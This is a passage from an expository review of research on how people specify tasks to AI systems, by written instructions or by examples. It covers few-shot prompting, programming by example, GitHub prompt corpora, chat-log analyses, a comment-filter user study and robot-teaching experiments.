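# Why People Steer AI with Words Rather Than Examples

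## Instructions, examples and demonstrations

People can steer an AI system by describing the behaviour they want, as when they type a request to a chatbot, or by giving examples of it, as when they fill in the first cells of a spreadsheet column and let the software complete the rest. Researchers have been building software that works from examples since the mid-1980s, and today's language models accept both descriptions and examples. Several studies nonetheless report that people turn to words first, and some report that people keep using words after examples have worked better. The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from small studies.

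The *specification* is everything a person gives a system to tell it what behaviour they want. An *instruction* describes that behaviour in words, for example as a rule, a goal or a restriction. An *example* is a single case that shows the wanted result, usually an input with its correct output. A *demonstration* is an example that also shows the steps taken to reach the result. Demonstrations matter most for an *agent*, an AI system that takes many steps with tools or software to finish a task. Whichever form people choose, the system will meet cases that are not in the specification. *Generalisation* means applying the specification to those cases.

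Published work uses these words more loosely. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, uses "demonstration" for any worked case in a prompt (the input a person gives the model). *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, uses "exemplars" for examples and "directives" for what most people would call instructions or questions.

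### One task in several forms

Suppose a small software company wants a language model to sort support emails into urgent and not urgent. The support manager could write an instruction:

> Label an email urgent if the customer cannot use the service or has lost money. Label every other email not urgent, whatever its tone.

She could instead give four labelled examples:

> "Nobody in our office has been able to log in since nine." Urgent.
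>
> "How do I put our new logo on invoices?" Not urgent.
>
> "THIRD TIME ASKING!!! When will you add dark mode?" Not urgent.
>
> "Whenever you have a minute: you charged my card twice this month." Urgent.

Or she could give both together:

> Label an email urgent if the customer cannot use the service or has lost money. Label every other email not urgent, whatever its tone. Here are four emails, already sorted: "Nobody in our office has been able to log in since nine" (urgent); "How do I put our new logo on invoices?" (not urgent); "THIRD TIME ASKING!!! When will you add dark mode?" (not urgent); "Whenever you have a minute: you charged my card twice this month" (urgent).

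To specify the task by demonstration, a support worker would record herself opening the email about the double charge, looking up the customer's payments, finding two charges and setting the flag. The recording shows that she checked the complaint before acting on it, which the four labels don't show.

*Zero-shot prompting* gives a model no examples in the prompt, and *few-shot prompting* gives it a few. The few-shot format that Brown and colleagues illustrate also has a line of instruction above the examples, like the manager's combined version. Comparing zero-shot with few-shot prompting in that format therefore measures what examples add to an instruction, not how well they would work alone.

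The forms also overlap. "Label an email urgent if it says something like 'we can't log in'" is an instruction that contains an example. A label that reads "urgent, lost money" adds part of a rule to a case. If the manager corrects a wrong label, she supplies an example, and if she adds "billing errors always count", she also supplies an instruction. When a user corrects a wrong output in the software described in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012), the correction becomes another example.

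An example can also carry an unwritten instruction. Schulhoff and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs "Night" with "Noche" and then leaves a blank after "Morning", which amounts to a request for a Spanish translation. Demonstrations can overlap with other kinds of input too. In *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019) had a user teach an agent to land a simulated spacecraft by choosing, at each step, among short clips of what the craft could do next. Each choice both demonstrated a good move and ranked it above the alternatives. Earlier in the procedure, the user had also given plain examples by labelling about 400 video frames for each condition the craft should reach, such as level and nearly still. Anyone counting how often people use instructions and examples has to decide how to classify such mixtures, and that decision can change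 the totals.

### How a language model uses examples in its prompt

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the text so far. Its parameters, the numbers that fix these probabilities, take their values during training, and a prompt changes none of them. For a prompt *T* and an answer *A* made up of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the probability of the answer is

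$$p(A \mid T) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid T, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$$

Examples work because they are part of *T*. After four emails, each followed by "urgent" or "not urgent", the most likely continuation of a fifth email is one of those labels, and in a capable model it tends to be the one that fits the pattern. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learn" is misleading, since the skill may already have been in the training data, and *Translate the word "cheese" to French* hardly teaches a model any French. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes examples as a way to activate knowledge from training. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task or recognises one from its training.

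Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) propose a more specific mechanism in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They argue that attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text, has the same mathematical form as a step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts parameters during training. The examples would then act like a brief, temporary round of training. In their experiments, they found that learning from examples in the prompt resembled actual training in several respects, which supports the analogy but does not establish that the model works this way.

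### How programming by example infers a program

In *programming by example*, the software infers a program from the user's examples or demonstrations, then runs it on the rest of the data. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) defines the problem as finding a program ρ such that ρ(*X*ᵢ) = *Y*ᵢ for every *i*, given inputs *X*ᵢ and outputs *Y*ᵢ. The program should also produce the right outputs for new inputs. The simplest method is to try programs until one fits. In practice, designers make the search manageable by restricting the language the program can be written in. The language behind Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, consists mainly of operations for cutting up text, joining it and matching common patterns.

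Gulwani and colleagues illustrate a less crude search with a column of phone numbers that a user wants in a single format. For each example, the algorithm builds the set of all programs in its language that turn the input into the output. Even one phone number yields a huge set. To extract 706 from (425)-706-7709, a program could take the second number, the second-to-last run of letters and digits, or whatever is between the first and last hyphens. The algorithm then keeps the programs that work for all similar examples. Another entry, 510.220.5586, has no hyphens, so the algorithm discards the program that relies on them and the other two remain. Entries with no area code, such as 745-8139, must be handled differently, so the algorithm adds a condition that puts 425 in front of them. If several programs still fit, the algorithm ranks the simpler and more general ones higher.

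The user ends up with a small program that does the same thing every time. In *Programming by Examples*, Gulwani and Jain (2017) point out that such programs are readable, need very few examples and are supposed to be exactly right on any valid input. Gulwani and Jain recommend the method for simple, well-defined tasks and machine learning for "fuzzy" ones. Sorting emails by urgency is fuzzy because a program that only cuts and joins text can't reliably distinguish a customer who cannot log in from one who would like dark mode.

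The two techniques can work together. Li and Ellis fine-tuned a language model on pairs of programs and examples to propose programs in a general-purpose language, then discarded any that contradicted the user's examples. On a difficult set of text-editing problems, the chosen program was right on all the held-out cases 82% of the time, compared with 33% for Flash Fill. However, the model typically needed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem.

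### From few-shot prompts to plain requests

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In 2020 Brown and colleagues showed that a prompt could often adapt the model without this extra training. They typically put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, as many as would fit. They also tried instructions alone, which they called the most convenient but most challenging setting. They noted that even a person can struggle with a bare instruction, since someone asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" does not know which columns to include. GPT-3 generally did better with examples, and this few-shot prompting became the usual way to steer it.

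Plain requests often failed because GPT-3 was trained to continue text from the internet, where a request is not always followed by its answer. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn (2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*) that a user who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a list of similar requests, about climate change or the big bang, instead of an explanation.

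Developers dealt with this by training models on instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten templates for each that phrased the task as an instruction, and fine-tuned a large model on the mixture. They grouped the datasets by type of task and excluded from training the whole group they would test on, so that success would mean following instructions for an unfamiliar kind of task. When neither model was given examples in the prompt, theirs beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Fine-tuning on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions gave much worse results. In models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, training on instructions made performance on unfamiliar tasks worse.

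Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors wrote good answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, and then ranked answers that models had produced. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers, and used the rankings to train it further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs with higher scores. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that these models, called InstructGPT, had become the default for its customers. It described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to reach through prompts. Because the contractors had in effect supplied examples during training, users no longer needed to supply them with every request.

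People's prompts changed as the models did. Ouyang and colleagues report that the prompts customers sent to GPT-3 generally weren't written as instructions. Many looked like the labelled emails above, a list of finished cases with the last answer missing. The team had so few instruction-like prompts that it had to ask contractors to write the first batch. Most customers then were people willing to experiment with a developer's tool, so their habits may not have been typical. Still, a record of what people type reflects both what they like and what the system could handle at the time.

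### Three meanings of "preference"

The statement that people prefer words to examples can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that people steer AI with words rather than examples can be about *first choice*, the form a person uses when nobody suggests one. To support it, a researcher would give people a task and an interface with no template, sample or hint, and record what they write before they see any results. People do not always choose words first. Gulwani and colleagues studied Excel help forums and found that novices asking experts for a program mostly gave one or more input-output examples and nothing else. Those novices were writing to other people about reformatting text, which is easy to show and awkward to describe. A manager who starts with a written rule for her support emails has not made a mistake, because she has not yet had anything to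 compare it with.

It can also be a claim about *stated preference*, meaning which form people say they like better after using both. The evidence would come from people who had tried both forms on comparable tasks, some starting with instructions and some with examples, and then said which they preferred. They might favour instructions because writing them is quicker or more familiar. Their answer can be sound even if examples produce better output, because the question was about liking. In the InstructGPT paper, contractors preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but they were judging answers, so the figure doesn't measure how people like to specify a task.

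*Preference against results* means continuing to use one form after seeing the other work better. Suppose the manager tries both on a hundred old emails, and the AI gets 80 right with her instruction and 90 with her four examples. She shows preference against results only if she has seen both scores and still uses the instruction alone. A researcher therefore has to establish that examples did better on that person's task, that the person knew it, and that they were free to switch and did not.

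Of the three, only a preference for the method with worse results suggests a mistake, and it does not prove one. Finding and labelling good examples for each new sorting task might take the manager an afternoon, and she may need a written rule anyway to show her staff or a customer who asks why his email waited. A researcher would need to know how much she valued having ten more emails in every hundred sorted correctly before calling her choice a mistake.

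## What people write when nobody suggests a form

### Ten people and a cooking chatbot

Few researchers have watched people choose for themselves how to tell an AI what they want. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) did so in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, asking ten people with no experience of designing prompts to improve a chatbot that guides users through a recipe. Participants worked in BotDesigner, a tool the team had built for designing chatbots without programming. They edited the bot's GPT-3 prompt, then chatted with the bot to see whether it had improved.

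In a task like this, an instruction might be "check that the cook has finished before moving on". An example would be a few lines of dialogue in which the bot does that. Only one participant added sample dialogue unasked. Others copied some into the prompt when the researchers told them to and saw a large improvement, but did not do it again. Two participants felt that using examples was "cheating".

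The result fits the idea that people try words first, but ten people are too few to show how common that is. Even in a random sample, one person in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, at 95% confidence.

Participants also started from a template that contained only instructions, which nudged them towards writing instructions themselves. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues raise this problem but doubt that it explains everything. The template can easily explain someone's first attempt, but it explains less well why a person who later pasted in some dialogue and saw it work didn't use it again.

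That later behaviour is closer to a preference held despite the results than to a first choice, because the participants had seen the improvement and could have added more dialogue. But they had seen dialogue work only once, on one bot, and after such a large improvement they may have thought the problem was solved. The two who spoke of cheating may have been thinking of the exercise, since copying out the desired conversation can look like avoiding a design task.

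The kind of task probably matters too. Unlike the reformatting that novices on Excel forums asked for, a cooking conversation can go in many directions, and a sample shows only one of them.

### Prompts stored in software

*Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026) provides a much larger sample, 57,640 different prompts that developers built into public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most are fixed texts with gaps, which the program fills with a new question or document each time it runs. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1, check every prompt for twelve prompting techniques. Giving the model a role, as in "You are an expert doctor", made up more than 45% of the techniques it found. Sample outputs shown without their inputs, which the paper calls output demonstrations, made up 3.34%.

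It does not follow that 3.34% of prompts contain sample outputs. The percentages are shares of technique labels, and a prompt can have several labels. They do set a ceiling, though. Suppose there are *N* prompts and *T* labels. GPT-4.1 recorded each technique at most once per prompt, so there cannot be more role labels than prompts, and 0.45*T* is less than *N*. The number of prompts with sample outputs is therefore

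$$0.0334\,T < \frac{0.0334}{0.45}\,N \approx 0.074\,N$$

or fewer than about 7.4% of all prompts.

Basmov and colleagues put few-shot examples, which show inputs as well as outputs, in a separate category. This category is less common than instructions that break a task into steps, which make up 10.34% of labels, so by the same arithmetic, fewer than 23% of prompts contain few-shot examples. Another part of the analysis gives a similar upper limit. The researchers had the model divide each prompt into pieces and name each piece's function. Prompts had 6.85 pieces on average, and less than 2.9% of all pieces were examples, so at most about one prompt in five contained any.

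Developers elaborated on their requests, mostly in words. Only 4% of the prompts stated a task and nothing else. A third of the pieces that made up the prompts were constraints, such as a length limit or a required format, and one prompt had 155 of them. Role assignment remained popular. Basmov and colleagues point out that other researchers have found it does little for recent models, so a technique's popularity is evidently a poor guide to how well it works.

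In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) analyzed 2,163 prompt templates from PromptSet, a GitHub collection dating from January 2024. They kept only templates from projects that were still active and had drawn some interest from other programmers. Examples appeared in 19.9% of the templates, the lowest share of the seven components they looked for, while a statement of the task appeared in 86.7%. Some templates contain both, such as one that asks the model to write a Python function and supplies a finished weather-lookup function as a pattern to follow.

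A language model did the labelling here as well, and two people who checked 5% of the prompts put its precision at 86%. It labelled one template in five as containing examples, so even allowing for errors, developers in these projects used examples regularly, though much less often than instructions.

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) also started from PromptSet, so its evidence is not independent of Mao and colleagues'. The team traced 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 established projects and recorded by hand which part of the prompt each one altered. The table compares their results with the contents of Mao and colleagues' templates. The two teams defined their categories differently, so the rows match only roughly.

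| Part of the prompt | Share of templates that contain it | Share of changes to prompt parts |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the task | 86.7% | 0.2% |
| Context or background | 56.2% | 16.4% |
| Output format or style | 39.7% | 11.9% |
| Constraints (for changes, also specific instructions) | 35.7% | 60.4% |
| Role | 28.4% | 3.2% |
| Examples | 19.9% | 8.0% |

Most templates state a task, but developers almost never revise that statement, so a part can be common and still account for few changes. Additions are better evidence of what developers use to improve a prompt. Developers added about 290 instructions or constraints and 33 examples, a ratio of nearly nine to one. They often added examples together with new instructions, which suggests that examples in these projects usually support a rule rather than replace it. The categories are imprecise, however. When two of the researchers separately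 coded the same 65 changes, their labels overlapped by 65% on average.

### What stored prompts leave out

When a program inserts an example while it is running, the example does not appear in the stored prompt. Basmov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that asks for a funny tweet in the style of several existing tweets. The program fetches those tweets each time it runs, so the stored prompt has only a placeholder for them. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to count placeholders meant for few-shot examples, but it may not be clear from a placeholder's name what will fill it.

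Other examples are stored elsewhere in the program. Tafreshipour and colleagues found many incomplete prompts in PromptSet, because developers often keep the task and the examples in separate variables and join them just before sending the prompt to the model. Mao and colleagues discarded very short prompts from the same collection, but their 19.9% may still be too low because longer fragments could also be missing their examples.

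GPT-4.1 also missed some clearly visible examples. Basmov and colleagues checked 100 prompts by hand and found that 98.5% of its decisions about techniques were right. Four of the 18 errors were sample outputs it had missed. Four misses in 100 prompts would hardly change the figure for role assignment, but they matter a good deal for a technique that GPT-4.1 found in at most 7% of prompts.

Many developers did not choose a form themselves. Before Basmov and colleagues removed copies, their collection had 85,209 prompts, and one of them appeared 580 times. That prompt has no examples and instructs the model to answer a question in detail from the text provided, and to say so if the answer isn't there. Model developers had also recommended role assignment, which may account for some of its popularity. The counts cannot separate people who copied a prompt or followed a company's advice from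 those who chose a form on their own.

A stored prompt may also be the result of several drafts. The developer could have tried examples, found that the model did just as well without them, and removed them. Mao and colleagues' own tests show how this might happen. They compared templates that only asked for output in JSON, a standard data format, with templates that also named and described each output field. Adding the names and descriptions raised GPT-4o's average score for following the format from 3.21 to 4.96 on a five-point scale. A developer who got that result from descriptions alone would have little reason to add an example.

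The project histories contain only a little evidence of developers trying examples and dropping them. Tafreshipour and colleagues counted about seven removals of examples, compared with 33 additions. But the histories don't include experiments that developers abandoned before saving a version. Developers also usually didn't explain the changes they did save. Only 21.9% of the accompanying notes mentioned the prompt, and most of those were something like "Update prompts".

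All three collections also come only from people who write Python and publish their code. None includes companies' private software, and Basmov and colleagues excluded prompts for agents that use tools in a loop.

### Examples in everyday chats

Chat logs should come closer to showing what people write by default, since a chat window usually offers little more than an empty box. Della Porta, Lambiase and Palomba (2025), in *Do Prompt Patterns Affect Code Quality?*, sorted developers' exchanges with ChatGPT by prompting technique, using DevGPT, a collection of conversations that people had shared on GitHub and the discussion site Hacker News. About 850 of the roughly 12,000 entries they classified, or 7%, contained examples. More than 10,000 were plain zero-shot requests, with no examples, no assigned role and no request to reason step by step.

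The plain requests may have been good enough. Della Porta and colleagues ran a code-checking tool on 7,583 files that ChatGPT had written in these exchanges and found no significant difference between techniques in the number of maintainability, security or reliability problems. But the tool could not check whether the code did what the developer wanted, and an example might have helped with that. DevGPT also includes only conversations that people chose to share, which may differ from those they kept private.

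A much higher figure comes from *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic checked 9,830 conversations from one week on Claude.ai for 11 behaviors that it regards as signs of skill with AI. Users gave "examples of what good looks like" in 41.1% of the conversations, more often than they specified a format or structure (30%) but less often than they clarified their goal before asking for help (51.1%).

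Examples appeared in roughly 53% of conversations where Claude produced something such as a document, an app or a piece of code, and in roughly 39% of the rest, a difference of 13.4 percentage points. People presumably have more use for examples when they want a finished product, and the choice between words and examples matters most in these conversations.

Anthropic found that users provided an example in 41.1% of conversations, which rules out the simple claim that people hardly ever use examples in chats. The figure is a weaker measure of what people try first, because the researchers looked for an example anywhere in the conversation. A user who wrote an instruction, disliked the answer and then pasted in a better one could have counted. Users refined Claude's work over several turns in 85.7% of the conversations, so they had many chances to add an example later.

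Counting whole conversations also raises the figure. Suppose that one message in fourteen contains an example, and that each message is independent of the others. A conversation with seven messages from the user would then contain at least one example with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{13}{14}\right)^7 \approx 0.40$$

Real messages are not independent, but the calculation shows that 7% and 41% could describe much the same habit.

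The sample and the classification method may have pushed the number up further. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, and warns that its users were probably early adopters already comfortable with AI. A Claude model marked each behaviour as present or absent for the whole conversation. The description "examples of what good looks like" might cover anything from a set of worked cases to a single paragraph that the user wanted Claude to imitate.

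What people ask for also affects how often they could use an example. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that looking up simple facts fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks in conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Someone who wants to know the capital of Mongolia has no reason to supply a sample answer. A log full of such questions would have a low rate of examples even if everyone used them whenever they could. To measure what people choose first, a researcher would need to count only the requests for which an example was a realistic option.

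Public chat logs also may not reflect how ordinary people write prompts. Much research on chatbot use relies on WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. Hicke and Tomlinson found that experienced, heavy users were over-represented in it. They also found large numbers of prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation, which seemed to come from programs rather than people typing. Any count of how often WildChat prompts include examples would therefore combine ordinary users with heavy users and, probably, scripts.

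Hicke and Tomlinson also followed 11,905 Copilot users from what was probably their first conversation. These users changed very little. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6–10%, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Heavy users behaved differently from early on, so practice does not explain most of the gap. Hicke and Tomlinson did not record whether anyone used examples. If the choice between instructions and examples is as persistent as the habits they measured, many people who begin with instructions will keep using them without ever comparing the two.

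## What people prefer after trying both

People who have only written instructions cannot say whether examples would have suited them better. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people build the same classifier with instructions and with examples, then asked which method they would rather use. Their results are the least favourable so far to the idea that people generally prefer words.

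### Three ways to build a comment filter

The participants were students at two American universities, mostly undergraduates, and none could program. They imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and built filters to remove the comments they did not want. Each participant first sorted 100 real comments into "keep" and "remove", removing 35 on average, which gave the researchers an answer key for that person. Participants often disagreed. On half the comments, at most 75% of them made the same choice, so no single filter would have suited everyone.

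Participants then used three tools in random order, with 15 minutes to build a filter in each:

- **Labelling.** The participant marked comments as "keep" or "remove", and a simple statistical classifier learned from the labels. After each batch, the tool picked out the comments whose predicted chance of removal was closest to even, since labels for those would teach the classifier most.
- **Rules.** The participant listed words and phrases. A rule might remove any comment that contained both an insult and the name of a political party. The tool suggested similar phrases and could catch variant spellings.
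- **Prompts.** The participant described the unwanted comments in ordinary language, and GPT-4 applied the description. One person wrote "Remove off-topic texts such as self-promotion unrelated to the current conversation." The tool also had space for examples of comments that did or did not fit.

Labelling specifies a filter by example. Rules and prompts are both instructions, although a list of keywords is much narrower than the requests people type to a chatbot. After using each tool, participants spent three minutes reviewing how well their filter had handled their own 100 comments, so they knew the results when they gave their opinions.

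### Which filters worked best

Wang and colleagues scored the filters mainly on precision, recall and a combination of the two called F1. Precision is the share of removed comments that the person wanted removed. Recall is the share of unwanted comments that the filter removed. If *TP* is the number of unwanted comments removed, *FP* the number of acceptable comments removed by mistake, and *FN* the number of unwanted comments left in place, then

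$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A filter that removes everything has perfect recall, but its precision is poor.

Prompts had the highest average F1, 0.141 above labels and 0.105 above rules. The advantage came mainly from recall, which was 0.205 higher than with labels and 0.232 higher than with rules. Precision did not differ significantly between prompts and either alternative. Average accuracy, the share of all 100 comments that a filter handled correctly, differed by at most 0.004 across the three methods.

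A filter can catch many more unwanted comments without being more accurate. Suppose a participant wants 35 of the 100 comments removed. Her rules remove 24 comments, 14 of them correctly, and her prompt removes 40, 22 of them correctly. Recall rises from 0.40 to 0.63 and F1 from 0.47 to 0.59, while precision slips from 0.58 to 0.55. These figures are invented, but the differences are close to the averages in the study. The prompt catches eight more unwanted comments but also removes eight more acceptable ones, so each filter classifies 69 of the 100 comments correctly.

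Whether the prompt is better therefore depends on which mistake bothers the user more. One participant said that seeing unwanted comments was far worse than missing a few harmless ones, so prompts were clearly the better tool for that person. Another worried about ending up in an echo chamber and preferred to let some unpleasant comments through. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to emphasise F1, since a filter that removed nothing would have been 65% accurate on average. Still, a participant who disliked both mistakes equally would have had little reason to choose prompts based on their results.

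Prompts were also quick. On average, prompt-written filters reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes. After that they improved little, and participants edited them less and less, while people using the other tools went on adding labels and keywords. The lead that prompts had over rules shrank by about a third in the last ten minutes:

| Time spent | F1 lead of prompts over labels | F1 lead of prompts over rules |
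|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.159 | 0.155 |
| 10 minutes | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| 15 minutes | 0.141 | 0.105 |

A longer session might have narrowed the gap further. Participants struggled to put fine distinctions into words, such as the difference between a threat and a comment that merely uses the word "shoot". They tended to add another category of unwanted comment rather than sharpen a description, and this helped recall but not precision. GPT-4 also sometimes made baffling decisions. It removed the comment "Jessica is the best" for one participant, and for another it left up a comment the participant had pasted in as an example of what to remove.

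### Which method people liked

Participants rated labelling as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than writing rules or prompts. They did not rate prompts as significantly easier to use or better suited to their needs. When they ranked the three methods for moderating comments in real life, similar numbers favoured each, and no method ranked significantly higher than another.

A moderate preference could go undetected in a sample of 37. If 24 participants had ranked prompts above labels and 13 had done the opposite, a simple count would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result does make a strong, general preference for prompts unlikely, at least among students doing this task. Counting the two tools that used written descriptions, rules and prompts, together as "words" doesn't help either, because someone choosing at random among the three tools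 would have put one of those two first two times out of three.

People's preferences depended on what they wanted to say. Labelling suited those who could recognize an unwanted comment but could not define it. One participant trusted an algorithm to find the pattern in their labels more than they trusted themselves to describe it, especially with so little time and experience. Another pointed out that people's tastes change without their noticing, but a written description stays the same until somebody edits it.

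People who already had a clear general preference found labelling frustrating. "I just want to focus on saying my preferences," said one, who could not see why that should take hundreds of small decisions. The same participant worried about what the classifier would learn if all the comments marked for removal happened to mention Texas. Prompts worked well for these people because a short description could cover many cases. One explained that a rule blocking a thousand unpleasant words has to list them all, but GPT-4 could generalize from ten.

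Rules suited narrow topics. A participant said that after a distressing event that affected them personally, such as a bombing, they would block every comment containing any of a short list of words. Rules also let people see exactly why a comment had disappeared. One participant acknowledged that prompts were better at catching things and added, "I just like the transparency of rules more."

That participant favoured a method they knew caught less. Both methods were ways of steering with words, and the preference was sensible. Someone who moderates comments for a community may have to justify each removal, and a matching phrase is easier to point to than GPT-4's reading of a paragraph.

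In this experiment, a method that used words had the highest average F1, but many participants still preferred to label examples after seeing their own scores. This differs from the usual claim that people stick with words even when examples work better. Some of these participants may have preferred labelling even though it worked worse for them. The averages aren't enough to tell how many, because labelling may have worked well for some of the people who ranked it first.

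Participants' reasons also included burdens that F1 doesn't measure, some of which favoured prompts. To build a filter, they looked at an average of 133 comments when labelling, 127 when writing rules and 53 when writing prompts. Many of the comments were abusive, and a person who wants a filter to avoid abuse may not want to read 80 extra comments to build it by labelling. Labelling was still about as popular as prompting, which suggests that its lower mental effort mattered a good deal.

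### Why the comparison is not a clean one

The labels trained a simple classifier, while the prompts went to GPT-4, so the gap in F1 reflects the difference between the systems as well as the difference between words and examples. Wang and colleagues deliberately paired each method with the kind of system it is usually used with, which makes the test realistic for people choosing among existing tools. However, the test does not show how GPT-4 would have done with the same labelled comments in its prompt.

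The tool also encouraged participants to add examples to their prompts, and many did so when they could not explain a distinction, often by copying in comments that the filter had got wrong. Four added more than five examples. Others moved towards rules, listing the insults they wanted GPT-4 to look for. In the BotDesigner study, people mostly did without sample dialogue even after it had helped. These participants, by contrast, turned to examples once their descriptions had stopped improving, and they also had a place on the screen to enter them.

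Everyone had also labelled 100 comments before using any of the tools, which probably helped them notice what annoyed them and made the later descriptions easier to write. Someone starting from an empty prompt box at home has not had that preparation.

### Labelling cases and making them up

Liking labels also doesn't necessarily mean liking examples, because the two tasks involve different work. The tool supplied each comment, and participants labelled it by choosing between two buttons. Someone who adds examples to a chatbot prompt usually has to think of suitable inputs, write the right output for each and decide when there are enough.

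The support manager sorting her emails could do either. She could label supplied cases by marking each message in last month's inbox urgent or not urgent. Or she could compose an example, such as a polite message from a customer who has been charged twice, because she suspects the AI will mistake politeness for a lack of urgency. Composing takes more thought, but it lets her address a problem that may not appear in her inbox for weeks. Labelling depends on the cases available. One of Wang and colleagues' participants wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find enough of them among the comments to label.

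Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared the effort of teaching a computer in four ways. They asked 144 people recruited online to produce an answer themselves ("showing"), give a supplied answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down ("categorizing"), choose the better of two answers ("sorting"), and pick out the part of a case that was best or that most justified the answer ("evaluating"). Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning photographs.

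Koppol and colleagues count the possible responses that each way of teaching allows. A thumb can go up or down, so there are two. A demonstration in which the user picks one of four controls at each of *T* steps has

$$4^T$$

possible versions, which is already more than a million when *T* is 10. The researchers expected mental effort to rise with the number of possible responses. But showing and categorizing turned out to be the least demanding and most usable of the four, and evaluating was the worst. People evidently do not experience a demonstration as a million options to consider. They just try to land the spacecraft.

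The finding weakens the assumption that producing an example is always much harder than judging one, but it may not extend far beyond small tasks. Participants wrote one-word captions for photographs they were shown, so they never had to invent an input, such as a whole conversation or a borderline insult. They also had no option to describe the task in words, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have preferred giving an instruction to either kind of example.

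Asking whether people like examples is therefore too vague. People may like a tool that gives them cases to judge, yet never write four good examples for a prompt. The filter study supports the idea that people like judging cases, but it doesn't show whether they would write their own examples.

### Free choice when teaching robots

Robotics researchers have often let people mix several ways of teaching, which shows what people prefer to use when all the options are available. But most of these experiments leave out language, so they provide more evidence about demonstrations, labels and feedback than about words.

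*Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues, 2011) describes a first pilot in which six people taught what they believed was a computer program to build a wall of coloured blocks in a virtual world. A hidden person was playing the student. The teachers could type anything they liked and could also move blocks themselves. They named objects, stated rules such as putting the red blocks down first, talked the student through each step and commented on its work. Sometimes they did the job themselves and told the student to watch. They mixed these methods so closely that it would be hard to say which one a teacher had chosen. The paper gives no counts for the pilot, so we can't tell whether the teachers relied mainly on words.

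The learner's behaviour affected how people taught. In a second pilot, five people typed instructions to a small wheeled robot, which a hidden person again controlled. When the robot could not reply, the teachers used a style closer to programming and just walked it through the task. Their instructions became more complex after the robot did as it was told and simpler after it made mistakes. A person's apparent preference may therefore depend on how capable the learner seems.

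For the main study, Kaochar and colleagues replaced free typing with an interface for teaching a simulated drone to find cargo boats. The twelve participants could demonstrate a procedure by giving the drone a sequence of commands, label boats on a map as examples, or give feedback with happy and frowning faces. Most used demonstration, and two used nothing else, but some tried to teach the whole task by labelling. They used feedback least and gave 62.5% of it in the last third of the session, compared with 7.5% in the first third. They seem to have used it mainly to refine what they had already taught.

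*Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (Kaochar, Peralta and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger experiment by members of the same team, in which 44 people taught a simulated robot a complex task using several techniques. Their teaching styles again varied considerably.

Demonstration was far less popular when people taught a real robot arm to play minigolf. In *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning* (Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer, 2025), 18 people with no experience of the robot used a screen to respond to each pair of strokes. They could pick the better stroke, mark one to follow or avoid, adjust the speed or the amount of variation, or return to a saved stroke. They could also take hold of the arm and show it what to do. A comparison group of 15 could only say which strokes they preferred. Robots taught by people with the full set of options averaged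 about 26 successful strokes out of 80, compared with 8 for those taught by the comparison group.

Few participants gave demonstrations. *The Power of Combined Modalities in Interactive Robot Learning* (Beierling and Vollmer, 2024), an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that demonstrations made up 0.67% of all interactions and that 25% of participants tried them. The 2025 paper gives a count of only two. By contrast, 93.75% of participants marked strokes to avoid, and the same share adjusted the speed.

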